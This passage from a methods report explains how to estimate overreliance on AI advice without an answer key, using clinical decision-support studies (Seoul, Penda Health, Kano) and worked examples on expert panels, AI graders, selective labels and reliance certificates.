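Without an answer key, a researcher needs another way to judge the advice in order to narrow the possible values of W, the share of wrong advice that people follow. The best substitute depends on why the key is missing.

Even a very personal decision usually involves some facts that an expert can check, so it's worth separating the pieces of advice before giving up on an answer key. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a job offer in another city. It tells her that she can claim her moving costs against tax, recommends a two-year lease because rents there are about to rise, and advises her to take the job. An expert could check the first point against the tax rules, though nobody has. The second can't be checked until it's clear whether rents rose. The third depends on how much she values a higher salary against living near her parents,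 and two sensible people in her position could choose differently.

### Ask experts to judge the advice and the response

Hospitals have a lot of experience with unchecked answers. Their prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these warnings. The studies' reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians working from published guidelines, judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction warnings alone, the range was 0% to 95%.

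Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, judged both the alert and the response, which is what a measure of reliance needs. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital:

| Panel's view of the alert | Physician followed it | Physician overrode it | Total |
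|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Inappropriate | 14 | 340 | 354 |
| **Total** | **27** | **355** | **382** |

Physicians followed only 7% of the alerts, but 92% of their responses were appropriate because nearly all the alerts were wrong for the patient. They followed 46% of the appropriate alerts and 4% of the inappropriate ones. The 4% includes six cases where the panel couldn't decide whether the response was right. The researchers chose kinds of alerts that physicians often overrode, so these figures don't describe the hospital's alerts in general.

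The review also corrected the log. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed because physicians cancelled the order after the warning. But the patients' records showed that physicians had often ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted those cases as overrides, which left at most 27 of the 182 alerts as followed.

A panel in Kenya came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a newer kind of alert. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the tool in which family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The physicians rated 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at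 least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses justified.

The 716 unjustified responses can't be mainly overreliance, because the panel rated only 42 alerts as bad. At least 674 of the responses concerned advice rated neutral or better, and most of the 716 were presumably failures to act fully on good advice. At least 289 must have been partial following, since clinicians ignored or fully followed only 427 alerts. How partial following is counted therefore matters a great deal, and the follow-through rate is 77% if it counts as following and 20% if it doesn't.

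The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often clinicians trusted a green signal that was wrong. An earlier Penda study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), suggests this could be a problem. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits and found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 34% of the visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green.

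### Decide what the experts should know and how strictly they should judge

A panel's verdict depends on what its members can see. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, read feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient and rated both versions without knowing which was which. (An error in the software spoiled the blinding at first, so the ratings come from the later visits.)

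Health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, but the on-site physicians saw little or no improvement. Academic physicians worked only from the written records of 59 patients, and by their ratings the feedback cut the share of plans containing an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients showed a drop of four points, which could easily be chance.

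Either group could be right. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks of high blood pressure, which seemed to account for much of the difference. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known better which treatments would work for them. Reviewers who have only the notes can't notice a symptom the health worker never wrote down, and a language model is good at making incomplete notes look thorough.

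The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the on-site physician's.

The result also depends on how strictly the experts define correct advice. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician found problems with the prescriptions of 206 patients, and the AI system had flagged all 206 patients. It had identified all the problems correctly for 121 of them, and for 71 of those 121 it also recommended the right action. Its advice was right for 100%, 59% or 34% of the 206 patients, depending on the standard.

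How much advice counts as wrong also depends on what reviewers are asked. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the Penda tool. They found that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but that 7.8% of cases contained an actively harmful recommendation. Before counting who followed wrong advice, a researcher needs to decide whether "wrong" means contrary to local guidelines or actively harmful.

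Experts also disagree with one another. When two physicians rated the same Penda visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. In Seoul, the kappa for whether a response was appropriate was 0.28, although kappa tends to be low when nearly every case gets the same label. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, perhaps because their reviewers applied detailed written criteria to the doctor's stated reason for an override.

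It's safest to have at least two experts answer each question before they see the assistant's advice. An expert who first reads a fluent but wrong recommendation may be persuaded by it, and a user's overreliance on that advice would then count as correct reliance. The experts also shouldn't know whether the user followed the advice.

### Correct for an AI grader's mistakes

Experts are expensive, so a company with millions of conversations will want a language model to grade the advice. Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort the overreliance rate.

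Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 10% are wrong. People follow 80% of the correct advice (C = 0.80) and 30% of the wrong advice (W = 0.30). A grader that is right 90% of the time on both kinds flags the advice it considers wrong:

| | Pieces | Flagged as wrong | Flagged and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | 100 | 90 | 27 |
| **Correct advice** | 900 | 90 | 72 |
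| **Total** | 1,000 | 180 | 99 |

People followed 99 of the 180 flagged pieces, so the company would report an overreliance rate of 55% instead of 30%. Half of the flagged advice was in fact correct, and the measured rate is an average of W and C:

measured overreliance = (share of flags that are right × W) + (share of flags that are mistaken × C)

Measured overreliance is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55. The error grows as the assistant improves. If only 1% of the advice were wrong, the same grader would flag nine wrong pieces and 99 correct ones as wrong, and measured overreliance would be 76%. The estimate of C is barely affected. In the original example, people followed 79% of the advice that the grader passed as correct, close to the true 80%.

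A simple remedy is to use the grader as a filter. Experts check the 180 flagged pieces, discard the 90 false flags, and find that people followed 27 of the remaining 90, or 30%. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged advice for errors the grader missed. That sample needs to be large, because only ten of the 820 unflagged pieces are wrong, and a sample of 100 would contain about one of them.

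All of this assumes that the grader's errors are independent of whether people follow the advice. Among the wrong pieces of advice, people are as likely to follow the ones the grader catches as the ones it misses, and the same goes for the correct pieces. The assumption is likely to fail if the grader and the assistant share mistakes, because users may also miss the plausible errors that the grader misses.

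Suppose the grader never flags correct advice but catches only the 50 most obvious of the 100 errors. People followed five of those 50 and 25 of the other 50. The true overreliance rate is 30%, but the rate calculated from the grader's labels would be 5/50, or 10%, and an expert check of the flagged advice wouldn't reveal the problem. Random grading errors usually raise measured overreliance, while errors that both the grader and people miss can lower it. A company can't tell which is happening unless experts check both the advice the grader flagged and the advice it didn't.

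*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and then judged whether the plans were valid. A separate program gave the correct verdicts. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones, so it judged 92% of the plans valid when only 55% were. Newer models would do much better on this task, but a grader can still share the assistant's weaknesses.

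Korom and colleagues compared human and AI graders on the Penda records. By the physicians' ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The reduction was 22% by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% by o3's. The AI graders may have found larger reductions because they preferred plans that reflected advice from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Disagreement among the physicians could also explain the gap, since inconsistent ratings tend to make a real difference look smaller. The AI graders agreed with a physician slightly more often than a second physician did, which suggests that their ratings were reasonably consistent but doesn't rule out a shared bias.

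Penda also used the assistant to judge whether clinicians had followed its advice. After a red alert, a clinician could change the plan, and the tool would check it again. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits where the last signal in any category was still red, and told clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell from 35–40% to about 20%, but stayed near 40% among clinicians who were not shown the tool's output.

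This is good evidence that the alerts and coaching changed what clinicians wrote. But the rate, like feedback uptake, is a flawed measure of correct reliance because it counts an alert as a failure even when the clinician was right to overrule it. The physicians found no meaningful treatment error in about 32% of the visits where the treatment was left in red.

### Compare independent sources

A second grader can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another grader, also right 90% of the time, marks the same 1,000 pieces of advice, and the company counts a piece as wrong only when both graders flag it. If their errors are independent, they jointly flag 81 wrong pieces and nine correct ones. Measured overreliance is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 35%, much closer to the true 30%. If the second grader repeats all the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 55%.

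Two language models that learned from much of the same text are unlikely to be fully independent, so it would be better to compare a model with a different kind of source, such as a tax authority's website or a calculator. The experts can use disagreement between sources to decide where to spend their time. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when the sources are AIs.

### Wait for the outcome

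Some advice can't be checked against an outcome until later, such as a recommendation to sign a two-year lease because rents will rise. Even then, the outcome is a poor answer key for a single piece of advice.

One reason is luck. If rents had an 80% chance of rising, signing the longer lease was probably sound advice, but it will look like a mistake one time in five. Luck averages out across many similar cases, so a company can check whether rents rose in about 80% of the cases where its assistant gave that probability. If they did, that shows the advice was sound as a group, but it doesn't identify which individual pieces were wrong.

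The other reason is that people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose an assistant recommends that a credit union approve 100 loans. Staff approve 80 and turn down 20. A year later, eight of the 80 borrowers have defaulted. If we leave luck aside and count each default as wrong advice, staff followed wrong advice eight times. To calculate W, we also need to know how many of the 20 rejected applicants would have defaulted, but we can't observe that because they never got a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

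If none of the 20 rejected applicants would have defaulted, staff followed all eight pieces of wrong advice, and W is 100%. If all 20 would have defaulted, staff followed eight of 28 pieces of wrong advice, and W is 29%. Applying the other applicants' 10% default rate to these 20 makes both W and C exactly 80%. That amounts to assuming that staff can't tell good advice from bad, when the credit union wanted to find out whether they can.

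Sometimes researchers can collect the missing outcomes. Ordinary medical records contain test results only for patients a clinician chose to test. Abaluck and colleagues therefore offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had anaemia, and the health workers' first plans would have missed roughly nine in ten of those cases. The model's feedback led health workers to order more anaemia tests, but for patients who didn't have anaemia, so the share of cases missed hardly changed.

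The credit union could do something similar by lending to five of the 20 rejected applicants, chosen at random. If two of the five defaulted, it could estimate that about eight of the 20 would have, which gives a W of 8/16, or 50%. Five loans are too few for a reliable figure. The method is also acceptable only where a bad result does little harm.

### Randomly show or hide the advice

When nobody can force the decision, a researcher can still show the advice to a random half of users, as in the comparison for suggestions, and compare average later outcomes instead of edits. The averages include users who declined the advice. This only partly solves the problem, because it estimates the average effect of making the advice available to these users, given how they use it, rather than W.

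Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed results for 9,347 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than visits partly because a clinician may learn from one alert and apply the lesson to the next patient. Korom and colleagues had seen signs of this when the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts.

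Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial didn't establish that it did.

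A result near zero doesn't show how well clinicians relied on the advice. They might have ignored it, followed good advice that made little difference within two weeks, or followed some advice that helped and some that did harm. The panel judged only 42 of 1,000 red alerts at all unsafe or inappropriate, which makes the last explanation less likely. Even this limited inference requires both the trial and the panel's review. Measuring outcomes also requires very large samples when serious harm is rare. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

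### Judge how the person decided

No expert or later event can settle how much the woman with the job offer should value living near her parents. Even if she takes the job and is happy, she might also have been happy at home. A researcher still has at least three ways to assess whether she made the decision well, but none of them shows that she chose correctly.

The easiest substitute to log is whether she checked the advice, for example by opening a source, asking a follow-up question, or comparing the offer with her current pay. But checking doesn't guarantee good judgement. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every source the AI cited, and wrong advice still misled some of them. Not checking can also be sensible when little is at stake.

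A second standard is whether the choice fits her own aims. The researcher asks her to rank them before she sees any advice. Later, judges who haven't seen the assistant's recommendation decide which option fits her ranking best. If she put her parents first and salary third, then took the job after a conversation that was mostly about salary, the mismatch is worth investigating. However, good advice sometimes changes people's aims, and she may have realised that she was staying out of guilt. Asking her some months later whether she still agrees with the decision would help, although people tend to justify choices they can't undo.

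The third substitute is whether people respond to the quality of the AI's reasons. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment in which Landes and colleagues (2026) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People adopted badly justified advice at low rates, which Akbulut and colleagues take as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgments about sacrificing one life to save five, whether or not it came with an argument. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because a bad argument gives people something to object to, while a bare recommendation doesn't. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people followed AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty, although all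 the texts had passed a quality screen. So people may accept advice because it excuses what they already wanted to do.

A test of responsiveness should therefore keep the recommendation the same and randomly vary only the reasons:

responsiveness = adoption rate with good reasons − adoption rate with bad reasons

If 60% of people accept a recommendation with relevant reasons and 35% accept it with irrelevant ones, responsiveness is 25 percentage points. A result near zero would suggest that people follow the assistant regardless of the reasons it gives. It wouldn't show that any particular person was wrong to follow the recommendation, since she may have had good reasons of her own. Someone also has to decide which reasons are good, preferably by criteria that don't depend on the conclusion, such as whether the facts are true and relevant. It would be wrong to deliberately give people bad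 reasons for decisions about their real jobs or marriages, so researchers would have to use fictional or trivial choices.

### Test whether the recommendation is stable

A researcher can also examine the recommendation itself. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options. It puts the question to a model again in different forms and records whether the recommendation changes. For the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, the four tiers of tests would work like this:

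| Tier | What changes | Example | If the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask the same question ten times | No Warrant |
| 1 | The presentation | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | A narrower situation | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related situation | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

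The first of the four tiers at which the recommendation reverses determines its category, and a recommendation that doesn't reverse at any tier gets Strong Warrant. The main version takes about 30 queries per recommendation.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 everyday and professional questions from 22 topics, using seven models. The weakest model got No Warrant for 81 of its 100 recommendations, and the strongest got it for 25. They also had people answer the same questions. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59).

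A second set had 40 questions written or checked by experts, ten for each category. Across six models, the certificates matched the intended category on 30% to 60% of the questions, compared with about 25% for random assignment. But on the 30 questions where the experts had named a better option, every recommendation with a certificate above No Warrant matched the experts' choice.

That last result is some evidence that stable advice tends to be good advice, at least on questions where experts have a clear preference. But stability can't prove that advice is good, because a model with a fixed bias would give the same bad recommendation however anyone phrased the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge this, warning that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything.

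Agreement among people doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because people and models may repeat the same popular belief. People can also disagree on a question that has a factual answer. When asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, they split about 64% to 36%.

Instability is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the advice is bad. If two options are about equally good, a model may reasonably pick a different one each time, and a person loses nothing by following either. For the woman with the job offer, the most useful result might be Conditional Warrant. If the recommendation reverses for people with elderly parents, she knows which of her circumstances to think about.

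A measure of reliance could use the certificate to show how often people follow recommendations that the assistant wouldn't repeat. A high rate would suggest that people give too much weight to arbitrary answers. Vardi and Sedoc haven't tested whether seeing a certificate would change what people do.

### Match the substitute to the situation

| Situation | Substitute | Main error | Claim it allows |
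|---|---|---|---|
| An answer exists, and the sample is small | Experts who answer before seeing the advice | They disagree, or lack information that the user had | Users followed this share of the advice that these experts consider wrong |
| An answer exists, and the log is large | An AI grader, with experts checking samples of flagged and unflagged advice | False flags raise measured overreliance, and mistakes shared with the assistant can lower it | Overreliance probably lies within this range |
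| An answer exists, and several sources cover it | Agreement among sources of different kinds | The sources share a mistake | Users followed this share of the advice that independent sources contradict |
| The answer appears later | The outcome | Luck, and missing outcomes for advice that people declined | W lies between these limits, if the outcome is a fair test of the advice |
| The answer appears later, and withholding advice is safe | Showing the advice to a random half | Good and bad effects can cancel out | Making the advice available changed average outcomes by this much |
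| The choice depends on values | Signs of checking | People check and are still misled | Users looked at the evidence before following |
| The choice depends on values | Aims that people stated beforehand | Their aims may change for good reasons | The choice fits, or doesn't fit, what the person said they wanted |
| The choice depends on values | Randomly varied reasons | People may have good reasons of their own | On average, users respond to the quality of the reasons by this much |
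| The choice depends on values | A reliance certificate | A biased model can be perfectly stable | Users followed this share of the recommendations that changed under testing |
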